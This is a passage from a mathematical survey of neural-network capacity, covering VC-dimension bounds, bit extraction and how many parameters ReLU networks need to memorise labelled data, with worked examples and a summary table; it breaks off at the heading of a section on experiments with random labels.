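Telgarsky converts the number of pieces into an error rate. Suppose n evenly spaced points on the interval have alternating labels. A function with P linear pieces crosses the level 1/2 at most 2P − 1 times, so it divides the points into at most 2P groups with one predicted label each. In any group of three or more neighbouring points, at least a third of the predictions are wrong. The function therefore mislabels at least a fraction (n − 4P)/(3n) of all the points. With 1,048,576 points, a network with two hidden layers of 255 units has at most 256² = 65,536 pieces and mislabels at least a quarter of them. A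 composition of twenty tent maps labels every point correctly.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the comparison to functions of several inputs. For every positive integer k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from every function computed by a ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k units.

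A large number of pieces does not by itself give a network a large capacity. The network of twenty tent maps has a million pieces but only 121 parameters, so training cannot set the heights of those pieces independently. Telgarsky proved in a 2016 paper that if points are labeled at random and their number is large compared with the number of parameters times the square of the number of layers (and a logarithmic factor), even the best weights almost always mislabel at least a quarter of the points. To fit arbitrary labels, a network has to use its folds to extract information from its weights.

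### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Bit extraction is one way to do this. Suppose that three points have the labels 1, 0 and 1. Written after a binary point, the labels form the binary number 0.101, or 5/8, which a single weight can store. The network then recovers one digit at a time. The leading digit of the current number c is 1 if c is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Replacing c by 2c minus that digit removes the digit and moves the others one place to the left.

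| Step | Current number c | In binary | Digit | Next number, 2c − digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 0.101 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.010 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.100 | 1 | 0 |

ReLUs can carry out each step exactly. All the numbers here are multiples of 1/8, so a number below 1/2 is at most 3/8, and the digit equals

8 max(0, c − 3/8) − 8 max(0, c − 1/2)

A third ReLU in the same layer passes c to the next layer, which needs both c and the digit to compute 2c − digit. A network of only threshold units cannot do this, because a threshold unit that extracts the digit does not pass on the rest of c.

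To store more labels, arrange the points in a grid in which the row determines the weight and the column determines the digit. Nine points in three rows might have the labels 101, 011 and 110. The three weights are then a₁ = 5/8, a₂ = 3/8 and a₃ = 3/4. Let the input for row i and column j consist of two lists of three bits, u and v, with a single 1 at position i of u and at position j of v. The network works in three stages:

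1. The first hidden layer computes a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃, which equals the weight for row i.
2. The following layers extract all three digits of this weight.
3. For each column, a ReLU computes max(0, vⱼ + digitⱼ − 1), which is 1 only if the column is the right one and its digit is 1. The sum of these outputs is the label.

Each of the 512 labellings of the nine points corresponds to one choice of the three stored weights, with all other weights fixed, so the network shatters the grid. In general, n stored weights with m digits each are enough to shatter nm points. The same part of the network reads the digits for every row, so its size depends on m and not on n. If n and m are both about √N, the network has on the order of √N weights and can fit any labels on N points.

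In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) count n + 32m + 2 parameters in such a ReLU network, where n is the number of stored weights and m is the number of digits in each. For 50,000 points, 1,250 weights with 40 digits each give a total of 2,532 parameters. Baum's one-layer network for 50,000 points in general position has 52,259. The smaller network is much deeper, with 202 hidden layers, and some of its inputs skip most of them.

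Bit extraction reduces the number of weights a network needs, but not the total number of bits in them. By Baum's count of weight settings, W weights of b bits each can produce every labelling of N points only if bW is at least N, so a network with about √N weights needs about √N bits per weight. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), which studies networks whose outputs must withstand small shifts of the inputs, gives the same figure, up to logarithmic factors, for a memorising network with about √N parameters when the number of inputs is small.

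The method also saves less when the points are placed irregularly, because their coordinates, unlike those in the grid, do not directly specify which weight and which digit to read.

### From W log W to W²

Until the mid-1990s, it was unclear whether networks of continuous units could have a much larger VC dimension than threshold networks, and Maass included the question in a list of open problems. The W log W bound of Baum and Haussler covered only threshold networks. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, gave an upper bound of order W² for networks whose activation functions consist of finitely many polynomial pieces, a class that includes the ReLU. The true VC dimension might still have been only about W log W, in which case continuous networks could have learned reliably from about W log W examples,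 as threshold networks do.

In 1995, Koiran and Sontag's *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension* combined threshold units with linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. The paper adapted a construction that Goldberg and Jerrum had used for computer programs that operate on real numbers. The resulting network shatters the n² points of an n × n grid with 19n − 13 weights, so its VC dimension grows like W², where W is the number of weights. A purely linear network has a VC dimension of at most about W, and a pure threshold network is limited to order W log W. The mixed network exceeds both because its threshold units read the digits that encode the labels, while its linear units carry the remaining digits from layer to layer.

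The points can even lie on a line. Every whole number u from 0 to n² − 1 has the form nx + y, with x and y between 0 and n − 1. To find x, the network uses two threshold units for each candidate k to check whether u − nk lies between 0 and n − 1. It then computes y = u − nx and reads the label from the grid. This takes about 8n additional weights. With n = 224, about 6,000 weights can produce any labels on 50,176 points in a row, whereas a pure threshold network needs 50,175 first-layer units if the labels alternate.

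As in Sontag's constructions with one hidden layer, any sigmoid with a non-zero slope somewhere can replace both kinds of unit on a finite set of points. Koiran and Sontag also state that networks reach a capacity of order W² with any activation function made of finitely many twice-differentiable pieces, except possibly functions that are constant on each piece, straight lines, and straight lines with a few isolated points out of place. The ReLU is none of these, so the threshold bound fails for ReLU networks too.

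These networks become deeper as they grow, because each digit requires at least one more layer, but practical networks often have many weights and few layers. For this case, *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, 1998) proved an upper bound of order WL log W + WL². If the number of layers stays fixed while the layers grow wider, the VC dimension is therefore of order W log W, as for threshold networks. The paper also limited the number of digits to about half the number of layers, which gives networks with a VC dimension of about WL/4. Such a network with a million weights and ten layers shatters a set of about 2.5 million points.

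### Counting regions layer by layer

The best upper bound for ReLU networks extends Cover's count in weight space to curved boundaries, as Karpinski and Macintyre's bound for sigmoid networks does. For ReLUs, the boundaries are the zero sets of polynomials, and a theorem from Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, limits how many regions such surfaces can create. In the form that Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir use, M polynomials of degree at most D in W variables, with M at least W, can produce at most

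2(2eMD/W)^W

different patterns of signs. For flat boundaries D is 1, and the limit is 2^(W+1) times the estimate (eM/W)^W for Cover's formula.

Fix N input points and treat all the parameters as variables. The argument divides the parameter space one layer at a time:

1. At each point, the weighted sum of a first-layer unit is linear in the parameters. With k₁ units there are Nk₁ such sums. Their signs divide the parameter space into regions, and within a region each unit is either active or inactive at each point.
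2. Inside one region, a first-layer output is either 0 or the weighted sum itself. The sums in the second layer multiply these outputs by further weights, so they are polynomials of degree 2. The signs of these Nk₂ polynomials subdivide the region.
3. Each later layer raises the degree by one and subdivides the regions again. Let Wᵢ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to i. By Warren's theorem, layer i multiplies the number of regions by at most 2(2eNkᵢi/Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ).
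4. After the last hidden layer, the network's output at each point is a polynomial of degree L + 1 within each region. Applying Warren's theorem to these N outputs limits the number of labellings that each region can produce.

The product of all these factors is an upper limit on the number of dichotomies. To shatter the points, it has to be at least 2^N, so N is at most

(L + 1) + W₁ log₂(2eNk₁/W₁) + … + W_(L+1) log₂(2eN(L + 1)/W_(L+1))

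Because no Wᵢ exceeds W, solving for N gives an upper bound of order WL log W. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved this bound by refining the 1998 argument.

The factor L comes from the exponents. In a threshold network, each layer's exponent is the number of its own weights, and the exponents add up to W. In a ReLU network, the weights of all earlier layers count again in the exponent of every later layer, because a ReLU's output still varies with those weights within a region. In bit extraction, for example, each stored weight contributes a new digit in later layers.

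A network of three ReLUs on points in the plane has 13 parameters, nine of them in the hidden layer, so the exponents in the inequality are 9 and 13. Its VC dimension is therefore at most 169, compared with about 4,460 for three logistic units. For 17 hidden ReLUs with 3,072 inputs, the VC dimension is at most about 960,000, which is 1.6 times Baum and Haussler's limit for threshold units. The architecture with twenty hidden layers of two ReLUs each can give alternating labels to a million points, but it cannot shatter any set of more than about 20,300.

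The position of the weights also matters, because a first-layer weight counts in every exponent and an output-layer weight counts in only one. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues therefore replace the number of layers with an effective depth, (W₁ + W₂ + …)/W, where Wᵢ is the number of parameters in the first i layers and W is the total. For ten inputs and two hidden layers of 200 units, most of the 42,601 parameters lie between the hidden layers, so the effective depth is 2.05 although the network has three layers of weights.

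#### How close the lower bound comes

Reading one digit per step gives a VC dimension of order WL, which lacks the logarithmic factor in the upper bound. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues recover most of that factor by reading r digits at once. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and use 2^r small networks, side by side, to detect which part contains the current number, and this determines its first r digits. Each step still needs the same number of layers, but its number of weights grows roughly like 2^r.

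With eight steps, the network has 42 hidden layers. If it reads one digit per step, each stored weight holds eight labels, and the network needs 258 other parameters. If it reads four digits per step, each stored weight holds 32 labels, and the network needs 2,130 other parameters. With 100,000 stored weights, reading four digits per step instead of one raises the number of points the network shatters from 800,000 to 3.2 million and increases the total number of parameters by less than 2%.

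The best choice of r is about half of log₂(W/L), which gives a VC dimension of order WL log(W/L). The upper bound differs only in having W instead of W/L inside the logarithm. The two rates agree unless the number of layers is almost as large as the number of weights. If L is proportional to W, the lower bound is of order W², which matches Goldberg and Jerrum's upper bound.

Bit extraction cannot do better, for the same reason that shallow networks cannot approximate the tent maps. As an m-digit binary number runs through all its values in order, its last digit changes 2^m − 1 times. A network that extracts this digit must have about that many linear pieces, and its depth and size limit the number of pieces. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues deduce that a ReLU network with L layers and W weights can extract at most L log₂(26W/L) digits from one number. There are at most W numbers to extract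 digits from, so the total is at most of order WL log(W/L).

The same counting method covers transformers. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies transformers with ReLU layers and hard attention, in which each position in a text copies information only from the positions with the highest score. The signs of the differences between scores determine which positions those are. Within a region of parameter space, these differences are again polynomials in the weights, so Warren's theorem still applies.

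For texts of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order WL log(TW), and some transformers reach order WL log(TW/L). Both bounds grow only logarithmically with text length. With a billion weights, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises log(TW) by a quarter. The proof does not cover softmax, which transformers normally use for attention. Softmax can simulate a logistic unit, so it poses the same difficulties as sigmoid networks.

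### Binary inputs at a fixed depth

When the inputs are binary and the depth is fixed, ReLUs have only a limited advantage over threshold units. *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) covers fixed-depth networks with piecewise polynomial activation functions, such as ReLUs, whose number of units grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs. Threshold networks of polynomial size and a larger but still fixed depth can compute the same functions of binary inputs, using only the weights −1, 0 and 1.

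The main difficulty is that a ReLU network may use weights of unlimited precision, as bit extraction does. For ReLUs, the proof that limited precision is enough runs as follows:

1. Copy units until each one feeds only a single unit in the next layer.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. If a unit's output has the weight −3, multiply the unit's own input weights and bias by 3 and replace −3 by −1. The network's output stays the same, because max(0, 3t) = 3 max(0, t). At the end, every weight between hidden units is −1, 0 or 1.
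3. For each binary input, write down the inequalities that determine which units are active and what the final label is. Products of adjustable weights no longer occur, so all the inequalities are linear in the remaining parameters and have small whole numbers as coefficients.
4. If such a system has any solution, it has one in fractions with numerators and denominators of limited length. For a network with 1,000 parameters after the copying step, about 23,000 binary digits are always enough.

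Threshold networks of small fixed depth can add and multiply numbers of this length, so they can replace the ReLU network's real-valued arithmetic with arithmetic on digits.

For binary inputs, then, replacing threshold units with ReLUs at a fixed depth can shrink a network, but at most polynomially. Maass cites a proof that networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of piecewise-linear sigmoids can compute functions that no fixed number of threshold units can compute at the same depth.

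The simulation is uninformative for deep networks, because the copying step can increase the number of units exponentially with depth. A network with s units and d layers may need about 1.5 × s^(d−1) units after copying. For s = 100 and d = 3 that is 15,000 units, and for d = 10 it is 1.5 × 10^18.

Maass's theorem also depends on how the inputs are encoded. With binary inputs, a threshold network can read each digit separately, and the proof extends to whole numbers in a fixed range. If a position on a line is given as a single real number, the network must first compute its digits, and its first layer needs a unit for every point where the output changes.

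## How many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit every data set

Using bit extraction, a deep ReLU network with about √N parameters can produce every labelling of N points that form a suitable grid. But to produce every labelling of almost every set of N points, a network needs a number of parameters proportional to N. This limit comes from a classical theorem that also applies to ReLU networks.

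### A lower limit of about N/2 parameters

Sontag proved in 1997 that a network with W parameters cannot shatter certain sets of 2W + 2 points, meaning produce every labelling of them, even after small shifts of the points. A network that can shatter almost every set of N points therefore needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, which is 25,000 for 50,000 points. The theorem covers logistic networks, and a slightly weaker version covers functions made of analytic pieces. Siegel (2024) states the lower bound of (N − 1)/2 for all piecewise polynomial activation functions, including the ReLU, in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*.

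The number 2W + 2 arises when the points lie in close pairs:

1. Take W + 1 pairs of points on a line, and label one point of each pair + and the other −.
2. The output of a network that fits these labels changes sign inside every pair. It therefore changes sign near W + 1 places that we chose freely.
3. The W parameters determine the function, and each function changes sign at only finitely many places. The lists of W + 1 places at which some function in the class changes sign therefore form a set of at most W dimensions in a space of W + 1 dimensions, like a surface in ordinary space.
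4. Such a set leaves gaps. If we choose the places inside a gap and put the points of each pair close enough together, no parameters fit the labels. The same is true after any small enough shift of the points.

With more input coordinates the count stays the same, because each required sign change still removes one degree of freedom from the possible positions.

Step 3 needs finitely many sign changes. The sine unit sin(γx) has only one parameter but changes sign at every multiple of π/γ. Two points can both be sign changes whenever their ratio is rational, and pairs with a rational ratio lie arbitrarily close to every pair of points. These pairs leave no gaps, and the sine unit shatters almost every set of any size.

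A network of three ReLUs on points in the plane has 13 parameters. By the theorem, the sets of 28 points that it cannot shatter have positive measure. The upper bound on its VC dimension is 169. For three logistic units, the theorem gives the same result at 28 points, while the upper bound on the VC dimension is about 4,460.

### Fewer units with two hidden layers

A number of parameters proportional to N is always enough to fit every data set of N points, even with real-valued targets. Zhang and colleagues constructed a network that does this with one hidden layer of N ReLUs and 2N + d parameters. A second hidden layer cannot reduce the number of parameters below Sontag's limit, but it greatly reduces the number of units. Yun and colleagues proved that two hidden layers of about 2√N ReLUs each can fit any targets between −1 and 1 on every set of N distinct points. For 50,000 points, two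 layers of 448 units are enough.

Their proof chooses the weights so that each point has its own pattern of active units. A simple version of this idea uses piecewise-linear sigmoids, each of which two ReLUs can replace:

1. Order the points along some direction and cut the line into k₁ adjoining stretches with k₂ points each, where k₂ is odd.
2. Give the first hidden layer one unit for each stretch. The unit's output rises from −1 to 1 across its own stretch and is constant elsewhere.
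3. A weighted sum of these outputs, plus a bias, can be any continuous function that is a straight line on each stretch. Let the sum that enters each second-layer unit run steeply up across one stretch, steeply down across the next, and so on.
4. Choose the lines so that the ith second-layer unit is between its two limits only at the ith point of each stretch, where its output equals that point's target. At every other point its output is 1 or −1.
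5. Let neighbouring second-layer units run in opposite directions. The outputs of 1 and −1 then cancel at every point, and the sum of the second layer is the target.

For a stretch with three points and targets y₁, y₂ and y₃, the second-layer outputs are as follows.

| Point | Unit 1 (rising) | Unit 2 (falling) | Unit 3 (rising) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | 1 | −1 | y₁ |
| 2 | 1 | y₂ | −1 | y₂ |
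| 3 | 1 | −1 | y₃ | y₃ |

On the next interval every unit goes in the opposite direction, so all the signs reverse and the sums again equal the targets. Each of the k₁k₂ weights between the layers sets the slope of one line and so fits one point. Replacing each sigmoid with a pair of ReLUs doubles the width of both layers, which gives 4N weights between them.

Yun and colleagues count 4N + (2d + 6)√N + 1 parameters. For 50,000 points, that is about 206,000 with ten inputs and 1.58 million with 3,072 inputs. A network with one hidden layer of N ReLUs, each with its own input weights, has about 600,000 parameters with ten inputs and 154 million with 3,072.

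Networks of this depth cannot use many fewer units and still fit every data set. Yun and colleagues showed this by counting the linear pieces of the output along a line, as Telgarsky did, and comparing that count with the number that alternating labels require. A network with one hidden layer of k ReLUs can fit every set of N points only if N ≤ k + 2. With two hidden layers of width w, N can be at most 2w² + w + 2, so fitting every set of 50,000 points requires a width of at least 158.

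They also extended the construction to deeper networks, which can fit any labels on a number of points proportional to the number of weights between their hidden layers. They compared this result with the upper bound on the VC dimension, which is larger by a factor of about L log W. Sontag's theorem gives a much closer limit on memorisation capacity, 2W + 1. If most of a network's parameters lie between its hidden layers, its memorisation capacity is therefore proportional to W at every depth, even though the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows with depth.

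For classification, adding a third hidden layer avoids multiplying the network's size by the number of classes. The method assigns each class a different real number, fits these numbers with the first two hidden layers, and uses four ReLUs per class in the third to convert the number into a separate output for each class. ImageNet has about a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Once inconsistently labelled images are removed, a network with hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 ReLUs can fit it. This network has 16 million weights after the first hidden layer. Yun and colleagues note that it is smaller than networks in practical use, but they do not address whether training would find its weights.

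For the 50,000 images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, the same theorem requires hidden layers of 448, 448 and 40 units, or 936 in all. If the data are in general position, a single hidden layer of 4N/d + 4C units is enough for C classes, which is 106 units for CIFAR-10. The first term, 4N/d, equals the size of Bubeck and colleagues' network for real targets.

The 106-unit figure assumes that the images are in general position, while the 936-unit figure holds for any distinct images. Even the smaller network has about 327,000 parameters, because each unit has 3,072 input weights. Assuming general position reduces the number of units needed, but it cannot bring the number of parameters below Sontag's limit, which already applies to almost every set.

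### Fewer parameters when the points are separated

A ReLU network can fit N points with far fewer than N parameters when the labels come from a fixed number of classes and the points stay at least some distance δ apart inside a ball of fixed size. The restriction on labels is needed because fitting arbitrary real targets exactly takes at least N parameters on any set of points. Sejun Park, Jaeho Lee, Chulhee Yun and Jinwoo Shin first showed this in 2021. Their deep networks of constant width use on the order of N^(2/3) + log(1/δ) parameters when the number of input coordinates is fixed. For 50,000 points, N^(2/3) is about 1,360.

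Vardi and colleagues reduced the number of parameters needed to order √N, up to logarithmic factors, with a three-stage construction that uses networks only 12 units wide. Any network that shatters even one set of N points needs at least on the order of √N parameters, so only the logarithmic factors could still be improved.

**Projecting to a line.** A single unit maps all the points to positions on a line. A random direction shrinks the distance between two given points by more than a factor of 1/s with probability at most about s√d. There are about N²/2 pairs of points, so if s is slightly below 1/(N²√d), some direction avoids this for all pairs at once. After rescaling, the positions are at least 2 apart and lie between 0 and

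R = 10N²√(πd)/δ

for points in a ball of radius 1. Their whole-number parts are therefore all different and have about log₂ R binary digits. For 50,000 points with ten coordinates and δ = 0.1, R is about 1.4 × 10^12, so 41 digits are enough.

The network divides the ordered points into blocks and stores two whole numbers, u and w, for each block. The digits of u are the positions of the block's points, written one after another, and the digits of w are their labels. To find the u and w for an input, the network computes two piecewise linear functions of the input's position that change only in the gaps between blocks.

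**Decoding and comparing.** The network reads the positions out of u one at a time by bit extraction and compares each with the input's position. A small subnetwork outputs 1 if the input lies between the stored whole number and the next one, and 0 if it is more than half a unit outside that interval. The spacing of 2 guarantees exactly one match. If the match signal is m, the stored label is t and labels have c digits, then

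max(0, t + 2^(c+1)(m − 1))

equals t when m = 1 and 0 when m = 0. The sum of these terms over the block is the label.

Suppose the projected positions are 2.3, 5.1, 9.6 and 12.4, with labels 3, 1, 2 and 3, and each block has two points. The network stores the following numbers.

| Block | Whole parts | u in binary | Labels | w in binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5 | 0010 0101 | 3, 1 | 11 01 |
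| 2 | 9, 12 | 1001 1100 | 2, 3 | 10 11 |

For the input 9.6, the second stage selects u = 10011100 and w = 1011. The first four digits of u are 9 in binary, which matches the integer part of the input, so the first two digits of w contribute 2. The next four digits of u are 12, which does not match, so they contribute 0. The output is 2, the correct label.

The square root comes from balancing the last two stages. At constant width, a lookup among B blocks needs depth proportional to B. Decoding needs depth proportional to the number of digits per block, which is bN/B if each point needs b digits. The total B + bN/B is smallest at B = √(bN), where it equals 2√(bN). In the example with ten classes, b is 41 + 4 = 45, so the best choice is about 1,500 blocks of 33 points. Each u then has about 1,350 binary digits, compared with 32 for an ordinary number in computer memory.

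Vardi and colleagues proved that a network can fit the data with fewer parameters if each has more digits. For any ε between 0 and 1/2, about N^(1−ε) parameters with about N^ε digits each are enough, and networks with so few parameters need that many digits, up to logarithmic factors. For a million points and ε = 1/4, this means about 32,000 parameters with about 32 digits each, before constants and logarithmic factors. If the depth is at most L, where L is no larger than √N, about N/L parameters are enough. Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound on the VC dimension implies that this number is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

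The method can also fit real targets approximately, by dividing their range into intervals of length ε and treating each interval as a class. The number of parameters then grows only in proportion to log(1/ε). The input layer adds d parameters, one for each coordinate of a point, so the √N term dominates only if d is at most about √N. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, so d is far larger than √N, which is about 224.

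These are growth rates, and the constants matter at realistic sizes. Yang and Yang give an explicit formula for the width and depth of a similar network. For the 50,000 points with ten coordinates, δ = 0.1 and ten classes, one choice of settings in the formula gives a width of 30, 1,657 hidden layers and about 1.5 million parameters, compared with about 100,000 for Zhang and colleagues' network. At width 30, the deep network has fewer parameters than Zhang and colleagues' only above roughly 16 million points.

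### How the two results fit together

Sontag's theorem requires about N/2 parameters to fit every data set, while Vardi and colleagues' network fits every separated set with far fewer. The results are compatible because the point sets that a small network cannot fit contain pairs of points that are extremely close together. Sontag's theorem gives no estimate of how close they have to be.

Siegel proved that a ReLU network needs at least N/6 parameters to produce every labelling of every set of N points in the unit ball with separation δ, if δ is below e^(−cN) for a certain constant c. For general piecewise polynomial activation functions, the proof requires δ to be below e^(−cN²).

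The proof again uses close pairs, but with a counting argument instead of the argument about dimensions. Place T evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and group them into T/2 pairs of neighbours. Choose any N/2 of the pairs, and label the left point of each pair + and the right point −. The network has to fit all binom(T/2, N/2) data sets that can be made this way.

Each parameter setting produces one pattern of signs on the whole grid. If no function in the class changes sign more than M times, at most M pairs have the signs + and −, so one pattern can serve at most binom(M, N/2) choices. The network therefore needs at least (T/4M)^(N/2) different patterns. By Warren's theorem it has at most (AT)^W, where A depends on the architecture but not on T. Hence

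(T/4M)^(N/2) ≤ (AT)^W

As T goes to infinity, M and A no longer matter, and the inequality gives W ≥ N/2, in agreement with Sontag. For a finite T, the grid has to be fine enough that T is large compared with M and A. Both can grow exponentially with the size of a ReLU network, since every additional layer can double the number of sign changes, so the proof needs an exponentially small separation. Once T exceeds both (4M)² and A², the inequality gives W ≥ N/6.

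For example, the architecture with twenty hidden layers of two ReLUs has 121 parameters, and its VC dimension is at most about 20,300. Siegel's inequality shows that it cannot fit all labellings of every set of 400 points with separation 2^(−200). If the points may be arbitrarily close together, Sontag's theorem shows that there are sets of 244 points whose labellings it cannot all fit.

The separated case covers most random data sets. If N points fall uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that some two are closer than δ = 1/N³ is at most 1/N. Since log(1/δ) is then 3 log N, a network with about √N parameters, up to logarithms, can fit any labels on all but a fraction 1/N of such sets. Sontag's unfittable sets have positive probability, so the network does not fit a random set with probability 1, but for 50,000 points it fails on at most 0.002% of sets.

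### Width, depth and the range between

Between polynomially and exponentially small separations, the exact number of parameters is unknown. Yang and Yang narrowed the range with networks of adjustable width w and depth L. For a fixed number of input coordinates, their networks can fit any labels from C classes on every δ-separated set of N points, with

w²L² log w at most of order N(log(1/δ) + log C)

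Their construction is a variant of the three stages above that decodes several points of a block at once, which makes the network wider and shallower.

If log(1/δ) and log C are at most of order log N, the number of hidden units, wL, is about √N up to logarithmic factors, so networks of different shapes need roughly the same number of units. The number of parameters is about w²L, or w times the number of units, so wider networks need more parameters.

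| Width | Depth | Hidden units | Parameters, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures are for a million points and ignore constants and logarithms. They show why a shallow network with √N units per layer still needs about one weight per point, while a deep, narrow network needs fewer.

In the other direction, Yang and Yang proved that w²L must be at least of the order of

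min{N, log(1/δ) + √(N log C)}

Their proof counts the same kind of pairs as Siegel's, but with C classes instead of two. The limit stays near √N until log(1/δ) reaches √N, then grows in proportion to log(1/δ), and reaches N when the separation δ is exponentially small.

At constant width, their networks have on the order of √(N log(1/δ)) parameters for a fixed number of classes. Vardi and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to log(1/δ) instead of its square root, so the new networks are smaller when the points are very close together. At both ends of the range of δ, the upper and lower limits agree up to logarithmic factors. The gap between them is widest when log(1/δ) is about √N, where the known networks have N^(3/4) parameters and the lower limit is √N. For 10,000 points, these are 1,000 and 100 parameters, ignoring constants.

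With arbitrary real targets there is no such range. Yang and Yang note that w²L must then be of order N however far apart the points are, and that this order is enough for every set of distinct points. For example, a ReLU network of width 224 with 14 hidden layers can fit any real targets on 50,000 distinct points on a line.

### Fitting a neighbourhood of every point

A network that fits the data points can still mislabel inputs very close to them. Robust memorisation requires the correct label everywhere within a distance μ of each data point. Let ε be half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. Balls of radius ε around the closest such pair touch, so robust memorisation is possible only if the robustness ratio ρ = μ/ε is below 1. *The Cost of Robustness* gives upper bounds on the number of parameters needed for the whole range of ρ, up to logarithmic factors and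 the d parameters of the input layer.

| Robustness ratio ρ | Enough parameters | Range of ρ for N = 50,000, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | up to 0.0000013 |
| up to 1/(5√d) | N d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2) | up to 0.063 |
| above that | N d² ρ⁴ | up to 1 |

The paper presents √N parameters as enough to fit any N distinct samples. Sontag's theorem rules this out without a condition on the distances between points, so the first row, which uses the construction of Vardi and colleagues, needs their separation assumption.

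The networks in the first two rows project the data to about log N dimensions, divide that space into a grid of cubes, number the cubes and then memorise a label for each number. If ρ is small enough, some position of the grid keeps every ball well inside one cube. For larger ρ, some balls cross the boundaries between cubes. The cube number should jump at these boundaries, but a ReLU network is continuous, so its output can only change steeply across a thin band.

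The network in the second row may therefore be wrong on an arbitrarily small but nonzero fraction of each ball. Adding some threshold units to the ReLUs removes this error without changing the growth rate. The jump of a threshold unit helps here, although it hinders bit extraction.

A large ρ already requires a wide first hidden layer. Take d + 1 points, one at the origin with label 2 and one at distance 1 along each coordinate axis with label 1. Here ε is 1/2, so the balls have radius ρ/2. If the first layer has m < d units, the input can move within a subspace of at least d − m dimensions without changing the units' outputs. The squared distances from the d axis points to this subspace add up to at most m, so one of them is at most m/d.

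If that axis point is less than ρ from the subspace, some point in its ball and some point in the origin's ball differ only by a vector in the subspace. The network then gives these two points the same output, although their labels differ. Robust memorisation therefore requires √(m/d) ≥ ρ, or m ≥ ρ²d. For N points, the first layer needs at least ρ² min(N − 1, d) units. With 50,000 points, 3,072 coordinates and ρ = 1/2, this bound is 768 units, which have about 2.4 million input weights. For ordinary memorisation of points in general position, 106 units are enough.

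The VC dimension also gives a lower bound of order √(N/(1 − ρ²)) on the number of parameters, which grows with ρ until it reaches √(Nd) for ρ close to 1. For the smallest values of ρ, the upper and lower bounds agree, so requiring robustness does not change how fast the number of parameters grows. For most larger values, the bounds still differ.

### One data set instead of all of them

All of these sizes are large enough for the worst labels, but a particular data set can be much easier to fit. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) bounds the size of a network for one given set with two classes. The proof covers each class with balls centred on some of its points. The balls may be large far from the other class but must be small near the boundary. If the two classes need M₁ and M₂ balls, a randomised algorithm constructs a network with two hidden layers of threshold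 units that fits the data with high probability. The number of units grows in proportion to M₁ but only logarithmically with M₂, and it also depends on the distance between the classes and the extent of the points within each ball.

The number of points does not appear in the bound, and networks of the same size exist even for infinite classes. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because the network has to fit only one labelling. If the labels follow no pattern, each point may need its own ball, and the number of units then grows in proportion to the size of the smaller class. This is more than the √N units, up to logarithms, that the best threshold networks use on separated points. Dirksen and colleagues proved that the linear growth in M₁ comes from their algorithm, not from a loose analysis.

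The table below collects the sizes for ReLU networks unless it names another unit. C is the number of classes.

| Result | Which sets of N points | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg and Jerrum | at least one set | any, two classes | at least order √N parameters |
| Sontag | almost every set | any, two classes | at least (N − 1)/2 parameters |
| Siegel | every set with separation δ, for δ below e^(−cN) | any, two classes | at least N/6 parameters |
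| Zhang and colleagues | every set | any real values | 2N + d parameters are enough |
| Yun and colleagues | every set | any values from −1 to 1 | two layers of about 2√N units are enough, with over 4N weights |
| Yun and colleagues | every set in general position | any, C classes | 4N/d + 4C units are enough |
| Park and colleagues | every δ-separated set | any, C classes | order N^(2/3) + log(1/δ) parameters are enough |
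| Vardi and colleagues | every δ-separated set, with 1/δ at most a power of N | any, C classes | order √N parameters, up to logarithms, plus d are enough |
| Yang and Yang | every δ-separated set, for fixed d | any, C classes | order √(N(log(1/δ) + log C)) parameters are enough at constant width, if the logarithms are below order N |
| *The Cost of Robustness* | every set, with a ball around each point | any, two classes | at least ρ² min(N − 1, d) units in the first layer |
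| Dirksen and colleagues | one given set | its own, two classes | depends on the number and size of the balls and the distance between the classes, not on N (threshold units) |

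## How much trained networks fit in experiments

The capacity theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them. For a single threshold unit, the standard training procedure finds a separating hyperplane in finitely many steps whenever one exists. Training has no such guarantee for networks with hidden layers, so what a trained network fits in an experiment is only a lower limit on what it could fit with better weights.

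### Threshold units in the early 1960s

Experiments suggested a capacity of two patterns per weight before anyone had proved it. Cover presented the 1964 theorem as verifying experimental work by Koford and Brown. He cited a 1962 chapter by Widrow for Koford's result and a 1963 Stanford research review for Brown's.

The theorem also predicts how much the results of such experiments vary between runs. The number of random patterns that a unit with d weights can fit before its first failure has mean 2d and standard deviation √(2d). A unit with 17 weights fits 34 patterns on average, and a single run typically differs from this by about six. Averaging 100 runs reduces the uncertainty in the average to about 0.6 patterns, or 0.03 per weight.

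### Random labels on images

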